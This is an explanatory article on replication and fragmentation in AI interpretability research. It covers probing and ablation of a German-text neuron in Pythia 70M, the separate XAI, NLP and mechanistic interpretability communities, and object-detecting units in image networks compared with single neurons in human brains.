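# Replication and Fragmentation in AI Interpretability Research

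## What interpretability claims say, and what it takes to repeat them

Interpretability is a branch of artificial-intelligence research in which researchers try to explain what happens inside neural networks, the layered programs behind chatbots, image classifiers and some weather forecasts. Engineers write the procedure that trains a network, but they don't write the computation that the trained network performs. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs are good enough. Researchers then examine the trained network to try to work out what its parts do.

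Interpretability findings appear at machine-learning conferences, in neuroscience and applied-science journals, on company websites and on forums, but other researchers retest few of them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists under-reported reproducibility among the field's weaknesses and cites recent calls for claims that others can falsify and reproduce. How much a replication would prove depends on what the original paper claimed, and two papers can make very different claims about the same neuron.

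### One neuron in a small language model

A language model takes in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Pythia 70M is a small language model with 70 million weights and many public snapshots from its training. A *neuron*, or unit, is one number computed inside a network, and its value on a given input is its activation. *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues, 2023) studied a neuron that activates on German text, neuron 669 in layer 3 of Pythia 70M.

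They found it with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read a property from a network's internal values. For each neuron, they collected 10,000 activations on German and 10,000 on English, all from European Parliament text, and the probe learned a single threshold to separate the two. On held-out examples, the probe for neuron 669 had an F1 score of 0.97. (F1 combines the share of German examples the probe identifies with the share of its "German" labels that are correct; 1 is perfect.) Most probes use many neurons at once. With either kind, a good score shows only that a probe can read the information, not that the network uses it.

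Few neurons are this selective. Many are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. This may be because the network represents more properties than it has neurons, so properties have to share neurons. Researchers therefore often work with *features*. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, often as a direction, which is a particular combination of values across many neurons. "German text" is a feature that happens to correspond to one neuron. Later layers of Pythia 70M also recognise common German three-token sequences (trigrams), but these features do not correspond to single neurons.

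A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) searches for such directions without any labels. It is a second network, trained to rewrite a list of internal values $h$ as a sum of a few entries, called *latents*, from a large learned dictionary. In the standard version, training minimises

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i |z_i|$$

where $\hat h$ is the rebuilt list and $z_i$ is the strength of latent $i$. The first term penalises a bad reconstruction and the second pushes most latents to zero. The researcher picks $\lambda$, so the dictionary partly reflects that choice. The latents also come without names: a person or another language model looks at the text that activates each one most and writes a label.

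*Attribution methods* instead score how much each part of the input contributed to an output, such as how much each earlier word in a German sentence raised the probability of the next one. A common way to do this is to compute how much the output would change if that part of the input changed slightly. The scores don't show what happened in the layers between input and output, and Barez and colleagues warn that different attribution methods can produce substantially different explanations of the same prediction.

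Researchers use *ablation* to learn what a part of a network does: they remove or overwrite it and see what changes. Quirke and colleagues held neuron 669 at its average value on English text, ran the model on German, and saw its prediction error (the loss) rise by over 10%. The choice of replacement value matters. A neuron may never take the value zero, so setting it to zero can make the model go wrong simply because training never produced that state. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, point out that averages can fail the same way. If a component's values lie around a circle, their mean is in the empty centre. Copying in a value from another real input avoids this.

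*Activation patching* builds on that idea. It copies an internal value from one run of the model into another to test whether it causes the output. Rai and colleagues explain it with three runs:

- In the clean run, the model gets "The capital city of France is", answers "Paris", and the researcher saves every internal value.
- In the corrupt run, the prompt has Italy in place of France and the answer is "Rome".
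- In the patch run, the researcher repeats the Italy prompt but overwrites one component with its value from the France run.

If the answer shifts towards Paris, that component is at least partly sufficient to restore it. Patching an Italian value into the French run tests whether the component is necessary. Researchers usually measure the effect by the gap between the model's scores for "Paris" and "Rome". Using the probability of "Paris" instead can hide components that push against the right answer.

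Quirke and colleagues used patching to separate neuron 669's direct effect on the output from its indirect effect through later components. To measure the direct effect, they ablated the neuron while holding all later components at their normal values. They then did the reverse to measure the indirect effect. Both effects were large. The neuron directly raises the scores of common German tokens and barely changes those of common English ones. Indirectly, it enables later neurons that complete German trigrams and are inactive without it. A chain like this is a *circuit*, a subset of a network's parts and connections said to carry out one behaviour.

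### Five claims about the same neuron

A paper about neuron 669 could claim any of the following, from weakest to strongest:

1. It responds to German.
2. It responds only to German.
3. Removing it changes how well the model predicts German.
4. It is how the model predicts German.
5. The same is true in other models.

A probe score on held-out text is nearly enough to support the claim that a neuron responds to German. The claim also needs a *null baseline*, which is the same analysis run where there should be nothing to find. Pythia 70M has about 12,000 candidate neurons, and the one that best separates German from English will look somewhat good whatever the network has learned. One null baseline shuffles the German and English labels. A more demanding one uses an untrained network. German and English consist largely of different tokens, and some of that difference survives even random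 weights, so a probe may beat chance in a network that has learned nothing. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) lists the omission of such checks among the field's common pitfalls.

The claim that neuron 669 responds only to German covers all other text, but Quirke and colleagues compared German with just one other language. A neuron that responds to anything that isn't English, or to a few dozen frequent German words, could also have passed their test. Separating these explanations would require testing Dutch, Danish, French and computer code, and looking at weak activations as well as strong ones. This is a problem of *identifiability*, which is whether the evidence singles out one explanation or fits several equally well. Testing on more text would help for neuron 669, but it may not help when two different circuits produce the same behaviour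 and pass the same intervention tests. Lan and colleagues report that recent work suggests this situation may be fundamental to the field.

Pythia's outputs alone would not reveal a change in how it predicted the German trigrams over the course of training. Early on, the model already predicted them well, and ablating neuron 669 made almost no difference. By the end of training, it predicted them only marginally better but depended heavily on that neuron.

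Testing the claim about removal requires ablation with controls. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing the damage with that from ablating random components of matched size, and checking that unrelated behaviours stay intact. Quirke and colleagues made a more telling comparison, using neurons that detect German instead of random ones. They found 229 neurons that, at some point in training, separated German from English with an F1 of at least 0.85. Ablating these one at a time mostly had no noticeable effect on the loss in either language, so a neuron can track German very well without contributing much to the model's performance on German.

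Still, a null result from ablation is weaker evidence than it looks, because if several neurons carry the same information, removing any one of them may change nothing. The result also depends on the type of intervention. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2021) found that ablating about 400 neurons in one layer left the output unchanged, while shifting the values of a relatively small number produced roughly the expected errors. English is also an imperfect control for neuron 669, because ablation fixed the neuron at its English average, which should disturb English text very little almost by construction.

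The claim "It is how the model predicts German" needs much more evidence. Barez and colleagues measure necessity as the fraction of performance lost when a part is ablated, and sufficiency as the fraction that remains when everything else is ablated. Ablating neuron 669 raises the loss by about 10%, which leaves most of Pythia's ability to predict German intact, so the neuron cannot be the whole mechanism. The ablation more than doubled the loss on a set of 189 trigrams, which Quirke and colleagues had picked because ablation did a lot of damage on them. They say so and make no claim about German sequences in general. Their evidence supports the narrower claim that the neuron is "part of how this model completes certain German trigrams", which is still a good result. Barez and colleagues report that circuits usually explain 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour, and find that a circuit is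 rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once.

A claim about a specific neuron has to be reworded before it can apply to other models, because neuron numbers are arbitrary. Swapping two neurons within a layer, along with their connections, does not change what the network computes. Neuron 669 in layer 3 of one network therefore need not correspond to neuron 669 in layer 3 of another. The broader claim has to be that some neuron does this, that some direction does, or only that the model uses a similar procedure. Barez and colleagues call similarity of procedure *weak universality* and similarity of internal representations *strong universality*, and they judge that there is less evidence for the strong form.

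### Four ways to repeat a result

*Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) notes that the word "reproducibility" has different meanings between fields and even within one. Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, classify these meanings by whether the data and the analysis are the same as before or new. *Reproducibility in Evolutionary Computation* (2021) describes a similar scheme from a UK project funded by the Alan Turing Institute. Interpretability research studies trained models, so its definitions must also include the model.

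| Test | What it involves | Asked of neuron 669 |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Getting the same result from the original code, data and model | Does the original script again show a rise in loss of over 10%? |
| Replication | Testing the same claim afresh, with new code, data or models | Does newly written code find the rise on German novels? |
| Analytic robustness | Making other defensible choices of method on the same model and task | Does the rise survive a different kind of ablation? |
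| Generalisation to other models | Looking for the same thing in networks of another size, design or training run | Does a larger model have a German neuron that matters as much? |

A claim can pass any one of these checks and fail the next. For example, if the neuron responded just as strongly to Dutch, rerunning the original script would still give a probe score of exactly 0.97, but the claim that the neuron responds only to German would be false.

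Or suppose a second team wrote its own code, ran it on German novels, and found the same rise in loss. That would be a successful replication, but the size of the rise might still depend on the ablation method. Holding the neuron at its English average removes the information that the text is German and gives later layers a value they normally receive on English. A team that set the neuron to zero instead might measure a much smaller or larger effect. Even if every reasonable method gave the same result, the same architecture trained from another *seed* (the number that fixes the random choices in a training run) might represent German with fifty neurons, none of them important alone.

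A published number can also fail to reproduce even though the claim it supports is sound. Suppose the original script picked its German test passages at random and didn't record which ones. A rerun would draw different passages and might give 8%, which would still support the claim that the neuron matters for German.

In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), at least five analysts independently reanalysed the original data for each of 100 claims, each from a different published study. Only 34% of the reanalyses matched the original effect size within a narrow tolerance, and 57% did within a tolerance four times as wide. Yet 74% reached the original conclusion, while 24% found no effect or were inconclusive and 2% found the opposite effect. Whether a result held up therefore depends a good deal on whether one compares effect sizes or conclusions.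 There is no obvious reason to expect interpretability to be exempt, since a single ablation involves many analytic choices.

### What an exact copy settles

Researchers can re-examine a neuron far more easily in an artificial network than in a brain. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), an essay by a researcher of artificial networks, observes that a neuroscientist who reports an interesting neuron soon loses access to it, because electrodes come out, animals die and neurons change. Colleagues elsewhere never had access to it. An artificial network can be copied to many computers, where anyone can record every neuron, without noise, on as many inputs as they like, and find the network unchanged a year later. The essay's example is a car-detecting unit in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, which researchers at different institutions can all examine.

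This means reproduction takes little work, at least where the weights are public. It still often fails, and Pineau and colleagues list missing code and under-specified training procedures and metrics among the causes. They also point out that sharing code lets others repeat its mistakes, so reimplementing a method from its description is useful too. Rerunning the code checks whether the published script produces the published number. If the test text contained only two languages, or the ablation value was a poor choice, the rerun will have the same flaw.

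Copying a network does not make it easier to test a claim on other networks. *Neural encoding of pain is robust within but unstable between individuals* tests separately whether a relation between brain responses and pain ratings holds when the same people return for a second session and whether it holds in a different group of people. Repeating a test on the same artificial network takes almost no effort and gives almost identical results, so it provides little information. Testing a different group still requires training or obtaining other networks and searching each one from scratch, because the label "neuron 669" does not show where to look in them.

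## How the research came to be spread over separate communities

Researchers were looking inside neural networks long before interpretability was a field. Barez and colleagues begin their history with early studies of *hidden units*, the neurons between a network's input and its output. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton showed that a network could learn to represent a concept across several hidden units, and that some of those units encoded properties a person could recognise. Jeffrey Elman gave sentences one word at a time to a recurrent network, which carries a list of internal values forward from each word to the next. In 1991 he described how those values changed over the course of a sentence.

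When deep networks began to work well in the 2010s, researchers looked inside them too. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus found in 2014 that the early layers of an image network detected edges and the later layers detected more complex patterns. A year later, Andrej Karpathy and colleagues found neurons in recurrent networks that kept track of quotation marks, brackets and line length. The researchers who continued this work wrote for different audiences and went to different conferences.

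### Explanations for users

*Explainable AI* (XAI) is the research community that develops explanations of model outputs for users, domain experts and regulators. A typical XAI question is why a model made a single decision, such as flagging a patient's X-ray. Researchers might answer it with an attribution method that produces a heat map over the pixels. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes explanations for non-specialists from explanations for theorists, who want to test and refine hypotheses about how a network works.

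XAI soon spread well beyond computer science. *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature* (Jacovi, 2023) collected about 5,200 papers. Keyword searches found only 3,101 of them, partly because much of the work is older than the term "XAI", and the rest came from curated lists and citations. Jacovi describes communities in many fields that seldom interact or share venues, although a growing proportion of papers had authors from more than one field.

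The obvious way to test an explanation meant for users is to try it on users. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) counted how often researchers do this. They spent three months with a professional librarian refining a search of Scopus, a database of papers and preprints. The search returned 18,254 papers from the past decade with terms such as "explainable AI" or "interpretable machine learning" in the title or abstract. A second search kept only the 253 papers where "human" or "user" came just before a word like "test", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". Three people scored each of these papers, set aside 16 as off topic, and found that 128 had tested the explanations on people, or 0.7% of the 18,254.

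The true share is almost certainly higher. The search terms omit "user study", a very common name for this kind of experiment, and would also miss a phrase such as "40 radiologists took part" in an abstract. Suh and colleagues excluded workshop papers and papers in languages other than English. Their total also includes some work that uses explanations for scientific discovery, which may not need a user study. They argue that even a tenfold undercount would raise the figure only to 7%.

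A different method gives a higher figure. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three large machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. According to its answers, 11% of the papers included user studies. The model agreed with the researchers on 88% of a sample of 25 answers. User studies are more common at conferences on human-computer interaction, which the 617 papers do not cover. Testing on people is therefore uncommon in XAI, but 0.7% is too low an estimate. The quality of the tests is also a problem. Of the 128 papers in the Scopus search, 13 did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts.

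The language model also found that 56% of the 617 papers claimed to test *faithfulness*, meaning how closely an explanation matches what the network computes. A heat map can pass a test of whether doctors find it helpful and still fail a test of faithfulness, because the network may have been using something else in the image.

### Language researchers and the attention debate

Around 2016, researchers in natural language processing (NLP), which develops software for human language, began studying how neural networks represent grammar. They grew into a separate community, as Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) recount in *Mechanistic?*. Its members held the first BlackBoxNLP workshop in 2018, and ACL, a leading NLP conference, added a track for interpretability and analysis in 2020. In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) counted 90 papers on the subject at ACL and its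 sister conference EMNLP in 2020, and 160 in 2023.

Much of the early work used probes, and NLP researchers soon found problems with them. In 2018 and 2019 several groups reported that, in badly designed experiments, a probe could appear to extract more information from random word representations than from trained ones. Others responded with control tasks, simpler probes and measures of how complex a probe had to be. NLP researchers were therefore already discussing the null baselines described in the previous section before most of the current work on language models began.

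The other popular tool was *attention*, in which a model updates its representation of each token by taking a weighted average of information from other tokens. Because the weights add up to one, they look like an explanation of the model's output. If a model classifies a film review as negative and puts most of its weight on "dreadful", a reader may conclude, perhaps wrongly, that "dreadful" was the reason.

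In their 2019 paper *Attention is not Explanation*, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace challenged the idea that attention weights explain a model's predictions. They found that the weights often agreed poorly with other measures of which words mattered. For many inputs, they could also substitute very different weights and get almost the same prediction. They argued that if two incompatible sets of weights fit the output equally well, neither can be the explanation.

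Sarah Wiegreffe, later a co-author of *Mechanistic?*, replied the same year with Yuval Pinter in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They argued that attention can explain a prediction in the sense of giving a plausible account of it, even if other accounts are possible. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen new attention weights separately for each input while leaving the rest of the model unchanged, and so hadn't shown that any trained model would produce those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole models to match the original predictions with different attention. They succeeded to some extent, but the resulting weights were less useful than the originals for guiding a simpler model. They also found that equal weights did about as well on some datasets, which therefore can't settle whether attention is explanation.

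In less than a year, the exchange replaced a broad claim with narrower ones that people could test, though neither side won. Both papers appeared at NLP conferences, where the two sides read each other's work and used the same datasets.

### A second community studying the same models

The phrase *mechanistic interpretability* came from research on images. Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI began publishing a series called *Circuits* in the online journal Distill in March 2020. At that time, interpretability in computer vision mostly meant heat maps, and critics had begun to show that many of these were unreliable. Olah coined the term to distinguish circuit analysis from heat maps. Some of the group then moved to Anthropic, where in 2021 they started a second series, *Transformer Circuits*, about language models.

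Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that this programme was new in computer vision but continued existing work in language. The people it attracted often came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning. Many joined because they thought that language models might threaten humanity's survival and that understanding them would reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on blogs, on the forums LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, in chat groups, and at invitation-only workshops. Some in the wider safety community opposed publishing at all because they feared it would help others build more dangerous systems. Many NLP researchers didn't know that this second community existed.

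It became hard to say what "mechanistic" meant. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four uses:

1. In the narrow technical sense, it means research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network.
2. In the broad technical sense, it means any research on a network's internals.
3. In the narrow cultural sense, it means work by people from the mechanistic interpretability community.
4. In the broad cultural sense, it means all interpretability research on AI, especially on language models.

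Neuron 669, the German-text neuron from the previous section, shows the difference between the two technical senses. Training a probe on it is mechanistic only in the broad sense. Ablating it and measuring the change in the model's predictions is mechanistic in the narrow sense too. The cultural senses depend on who did the work. Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic researcher, classed activation patching as mechanistic in a 2022 guide to the field. He credited the technique to a paper on editing facts in language models, but classed that paper as not mechanistic. Two other groups had already applied the technique to neural networks in 2020.

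When mechanistic researchers began submitting papers to academic conferences, NLP researchers complained that the papers presented known methods as new. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackBoxNLP, wrote in 2023 that one paper had ignored about five years of work, including direct precedents and better baselines. Others joked that there was a time of year when everyone reinvents probing. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) also reports the mechanistic researchers' reply that detailed accounts of mechanisms offered deeper insight into how models behave.

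The reply is fair for some of the work on circuits, but too strong as a general defence of the newer work. Earlier studies had described individual *attention heads*, the units that compute attention weights, while work on *induction heads* in 2022 explained how heads cooperate to continue a repeated sequence. When a model reads "A B A B A", some heads help find an earlier "A" and others attend to the token after it, so the model predicts "B". But many NLP studies of single neurons had already run causal tests of their findings by intervening on the network, and Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that current mechanistic research rarely refers to causality.

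### Two older ideas in newer work

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a good test of the charge of rediscovery, because their origins are well known. In 1996 the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field described *sparse coding*, which makes the same trade-off between accuracy and sparsity as the standard SAE. Sparse coding finds the strength of each dictionary entry by solving a new optimisation problem for every input, while an SAE uses a trained encoder to estimate the strengths in a single step. The SAE is much faster, but its estimate may be worse than the one found by solving the optimisation problem in full.

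Barez and colleagues describe SAEs as building directly on this neuroscience tradition, rather than rediscovering it. The link with NLP is less direct, though NLP researchers were already using sparse representations to make word meanings readable in 2018. Saphra and Wiegreffe point to that work when they describe the rush of SAE papers that followed Anthropic's 2023 results. They also note that old criticisms of probes, including the lack of causal evidence, apply to SAEs.

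The second case concerns *finite-state automata*, simple machines with a fixed set of states and a rule for moving between them as they read each symbol. In 1992 C. Lee Giles and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to decide whether strings of 0s and 1s followed a grammar, then extracted automata from the networks. They divided the range of each hidden unit into intervals, treated each combination of intervals as a state, and recorded which state followed each symbol. After merging equivalent states, they could run the resulting automaton on new strings and compare it with the network.

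Barez and colleagues connect this to the search for circuits in language models some three decades later. Both try to replace many numbers with a smaller procedure that a person can follow. The automaton was easier to check because it had to give an answer for every string, whereas a circuit usually covers one behaviour on a chosen set of prompts. As with circuits now, the explanation also depended partly on the researcher's choices, because dividing the hidden units' values into finer intervals could give a different automaton.

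Citation data suggest one way the link could have been lost. In *Knowledge Transfer, Knowledge Gaps, and Knowledge Silos in Citation Networks*, Cunningham and Greene (2024) grouped 20,604 XAI-related papers by their citations and followed the groups over time. One group of neural-network papers split before 2005. The part on extracting rules from networks kept growing, while the part on recurrent and similar architectures broke up into applications and subfields. Extracting automata from recurrent networks belongs to both topics. NLP researchers have kept using automata theory to study language models, and Saphra and Wiegreffe call it a small but growing interest among mechanistic researchers.

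### What each venue checks

Before a conference or journal publishes a paper, reviewers judge whether it is new, whether its evidence supports its claims, and whether it addresses earlier work. They seldom rerun the experiments, but a reviewer from NLP can ask about a missing baseline. Preprint servers do only basic screening. On a forum, authors can usually post when they like, and criticism comes later in the comments, though some researchers have proposed more formal review after posting.

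Companies apply whatever internal review they choose, and it can vary from post to post on the same site. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits* site, for example, carries both long papers and short updates. In the October 2026 *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) ask readers to treat the results like thoughts or preliminary experiments that a colleague shares for a few minutes at a lab meeting. This clear warning can easily get lost when someone else cites the results.

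The same update shows how informal publishing can speed up research. In a paper earlier in 2026, Anthropic had introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a method for reading out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. A post on LessWrong then proposed the R-lens, a variant meant to be more faithful in early layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey adopted that change in their J++ lens and added their own. Mainly, they grouped similar internal values, fitted a separate lens to each group, and mostly discarded the groups that gave poor readings. They report that the J++ lens finds intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens. All three versions appeared within a year, which would be difficult if each had to wait for a conference.

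The J++ lens's developers made the comparison using their own tests. But they released the code, the trained lenses and an interactive demonstration, which is more than many peer-reviewed papers offer, so outsiders can start checking the results immediately. Informal updates also let the company publish results that are too small for a paper and would otherwise stay internal.

It is hard to say how much of the field depends on work without formal review, because there seems to be no published count. Barez and colleagues colour their citations orange for formally published work and green for everything else, including preprints, workshop papers and blog posts, but their colour key includes no totals. They warn against treating green as a sign of poor quality, since some of that work may have gone through substantial internal review.

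### How far apart the communities are

No one seems to have published a count of how often researchers in XAI, NLP interpretability and mechanistic interpretability cite or co-author with each other. Such a count would be difficult to make, because searching for a field's name can miss many of its papers. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched the Web of Science database and found 23 papers for 2024 under "mechanistic interpretability", against 1,963 under "explainable artificial intelligence". They point out that the database omits blogs and forums and that the search misses papers that don't use the phrase. The figure of 23 is far too low. The language model that Moshkovitz and colleagues used assigned 19% of their 617 papers to mechanistic interpretability, or roughly 117 papers in two years at three conferences.

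The closest measurement of co-authorship covers a related divide, between AI safety and AI ethics. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used keywords to sort 6,442 papers from 12 conferences into safety, ethics or a mixture. They place interpretability under safety and transparency under ethics, so their divide partly overlaps with the one between mechanistic interpretability and XAI. By their measure, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one side.

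Another of their results makes the gap look smaller. Within five steps through shared co-authors, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were connected, compared with 21.5% when the researchers shuffled the labels at random, so the separation is real but partial. They left out preprints and forum posts, where much of the early mechanistic work appeared, and did not measure whether people read each other's papers.

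In a network of 185,384 papers, Mosbach and colleagues found that most citations to NLP interpretability papers came from outside NLP interpretability, mainly from other parts of NLP. So the NLP interpretability community was not cut off from the rest of NLP, regardless of how closely it was linked to the mechanistic interpretability community. However, they had to use a classifier to guess most papers' topics, and it was often wrong.

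Cunningham and Greene found much more isolation in some applied areas, including work on soil and water emissions and on diagnosing COVID-19 from chest images. They cite a review of COVID-19 image models that concluded none was fit for clinical use, because of flaws in the machine-learning methods. They suggest that isolation contributed to such failures. This is plausible but unproven, because they didn't compare error rates in isolated and well-connected fields.

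The probe baselines are the clearest evidence that scattering research across communities delays corrections. NLP researchers had found the problem and published remedies by 2019, yet in 2023 Belinkov complained that a prominent paper on language models had missed the improved baselines. By contrast, the attention dispute produced a claim, a rebuttal and new tests within one year. These are only two cases, and nobody has measured the usual delay.

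Interpretability research likely came to be spread over separate communities for several reasons. A literature search may miss a forum post or a paper that uses another name for the same method. Popular tutorials on mechanistic interpretability often start their reading on language models with work from 2021 or 2022, after most of the arguments about probes and attention had taken place. The communities also run different tests, so a user study of a heat map and an ablation of a circuit can lead to incompatible conclusions about the same model that nobody compares.

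ACL has dropped a preprint policy that had discouraged mechanistic researchers from submitting, and mechanistic interpretability workshops now invite established NLP researchers to speak. But in 2024, Saphra and Wiegreffe found that mechanistic researchers still preferred general machine-learning conferences to specialised NLP venues, where reviewers would be most likely to know the earlier work.

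## Object-detecting neurons in image networks and in brains

Researchers who study single units in image networks borrowed many of their methods from neuroscience, along with an old argument about how much one cell can represent. In the 1960s, Jerzy Konorski and Jerome Lettvin independently proposed that a small group of cells, or even a single cell, might represent a familiar person or thing. Lettvin's example was a grandmother, and neuroscientists still use *grandmother cell* for a neuron that responds to only one person or object.

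### Neurons that respond to one actress

Doctors sometimes place electrodes deep in the brains of people with epilepsy to find where their seizures begin. *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) reported recordings from single neurons in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory. Some of these neurons responded to very different pictures of the same person. The best known responded to various photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston.

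Recordings from the human medial temporal lobe are good evidence that some neurons respond to a particular person regardless of how that person looks in a picture. According to the review *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*, researchers could tell from the firing of these neurons which person a patient was looking at, but generally not which picture of that person. The evidence that a neuron responds to nobody else is much weaker, because a patient can look at only about a hundred pictures in a session.

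Exceptions turned up even in these small sets. The Aniston neuron also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*, according to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*. *A theory of the brain*, which argues that the brain uses single cells to represent things, lists a neuron that fired to the Leaning Tower of Pisa and the Eiffel Tower but no other landmark, and another that fired to a spider and a snake but no other animal.

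In 2006 Stephen Waydo, Quian Quiroga and colleagues estimated that a neuron in this region responds to about 0.5% of the things a person can recognise. If an adult recognises 10,000 to 30,000 things, each neuron would respond to between 50 and 150 of them. Such a neuron would still look like a grandmother cell in most experiments. In a test with 100 unrelated pictures, more than half of these neurons would respond to none, and about three quarters of the rest would respond to exactly one.

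Real neurons vary more than this calculation assumes. In *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons*, only 785 of 4,917 recorded units responded to any of 100 pictures, so many neurons may be more selective than the average or may not respond to pictures at all. Quian Quiroga doesn't think neurons like the Aniston neuron are grandmother cells in the original sense, according to *The Value of Failure in Science*, a history of the idea, though popular accounts often linked the two.

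### Units that detect lamps and buses

A convolutional network, the usual kind of image network in the 2010s, applies the same small filter at every position in an image, producing a map of where the filter responds strongly. In this research, a "unit" in a convolutional layer usually means one filter together with its whole map.

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, studied a network trained to sort photographs into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries, without labels for the objects in them. For each unit, the researchers took the 60 images that activated it most and cut out the regions responsible. They then asked online workers to name the common theme and mark any images that didn't fit. The share of images that fitted was the unit's *precision*, and a unit needed more than 75% to count as having a clear theme.

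They counted 141 object detectors among the 256 units in the last convolutional layer. Fifteen responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps. The number of units per object correlated more strongly with how useful the object was for telling scenes apart (0.84) than with how often it appeared (0.54). This suggests that the network learned to detect objects because they helped with its task. But a unit's 60 strongest responses give no information about the lamps that a "lamp detector" misses.

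Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the workers with an automatic score. They compared their approach to the way neuroscientists study biological neurons, and cited the 2005 recordings. They assembled a set of images in which people had labelled the pixels belonging to about 1,200 concepts, including objects, materials and colours. For each unit $k$ they then:

1. recorded its activation at every position in every image;
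2. set a threshold that only the top 0.5% of those activations exceeded;
3. enlarged the unit's map to the size of the image and marked the region $M_k$ above the threshold;
4. compared that region with the region $L_c$ that people had labelled with concept $c$.

The score is the *intersection over union* (IoU), summed over the images $x$:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

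A unit counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score exceeded 0.04. This cutoff is low, since a unit that marks as many pixels as there are lamp pixels can pass with only 8% of its marked pixels on lamps. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that even the best displayed examples score no more than 0.3. The objection is partly unfair, because the fixed threshold for marking pixels limits the score. If a concept covers 5% of the pixels, a unit that marks 0.5% of them can't score above 0.1, even if every marked pixel is correct.

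The best evidence in *Network Dissection* that single units are special comes from a control experiment. Earlier work had found that random combinations of units were as easy to interpret as single units. To test this, Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 units of one layer, so that each new "unit" was a mixture of all the old ones. The rotation preserved all the information, and a matching adjustment to the next layer would leave the network's outputs unchanged. Yet the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Single units therefore matched human concepts better than random mixtures did, though this doesn't establish that the network used them as detectors for those concepts.

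### How a unit can score high and miss most of its class

Other researchers measured *class selectivity*, which compares a unit's responses to the classes that the network has to tell apart. If $\mu_{max}$ is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{-max}$ is its average on all other classes, then

$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\mu_{max}-\mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max}+\mu_{-max}}$$

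A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds only to a single class scores 1.

Suppose a test set has ten classes of 100 images each, and one class is butterflies. A unit has activation 10 on five butterflies and 0 on the other 95. Among the 900 remaining images, it has activation 9 on one and 0 on the rest. Its average activation is 0.5 on butterflies and 0.01 elsewhere, so its selectivity is 0.49/0.51, or 0.96. Its five strongest responses are all to butterflies, so its precision on those five images is 100%, but it misses 95% of butterflies.

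The formula can also understate how well a unit distinguishes a category. A unit with activation 11 on every butterfly and 10 on everything else has a selectivity of only 0.05, although a threshold of 10.5 would separate butterflies from the rest perfectly.

### Does removing a selective unit matter?

If a network relied mostly on its selective units, ablating them should raise its error more than ablating other units. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues tested this in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) by setting one unit at a time to zero and measuring the rise in error. They used three networks: a small one for handwritten digits, an 11-layer one for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and a 50-layer one for ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes).

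In the digit network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was close to zero (0.095). In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage, though this was mostly due to the early layers. Selective units were no more important than others in the ImageNet network either. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying networks through their most selective units might be misleading.

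Some of the researchers who had reported the object detectors replied a few months later in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018). They ablated units in networks of two designs and measured the effect on each class separately. One unit in a scene network responded to beds. Removing it lowered the network's accuracy over 365 kinds of scene from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered its accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. An average can easily hide a loss like this, because a drop of 23 points in one class out of 365 changes the overall figure by only 0.06 points.

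More than half the units in that layer caused a drop of over 10 points in at least one class when ablated. Some of this must be noise, since the researchers took the largest of 365 drops and tested each class on just 200 images. But they found smaller drops when they ablated random directions, made by rotating the units as in *Network Dissection*. They also trained a simple classifier on units from three networks to predict which class each ablation would damage most. Given only a unit's selectivity for each class, the classifier was right for 38% of the units in two other networks, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing.

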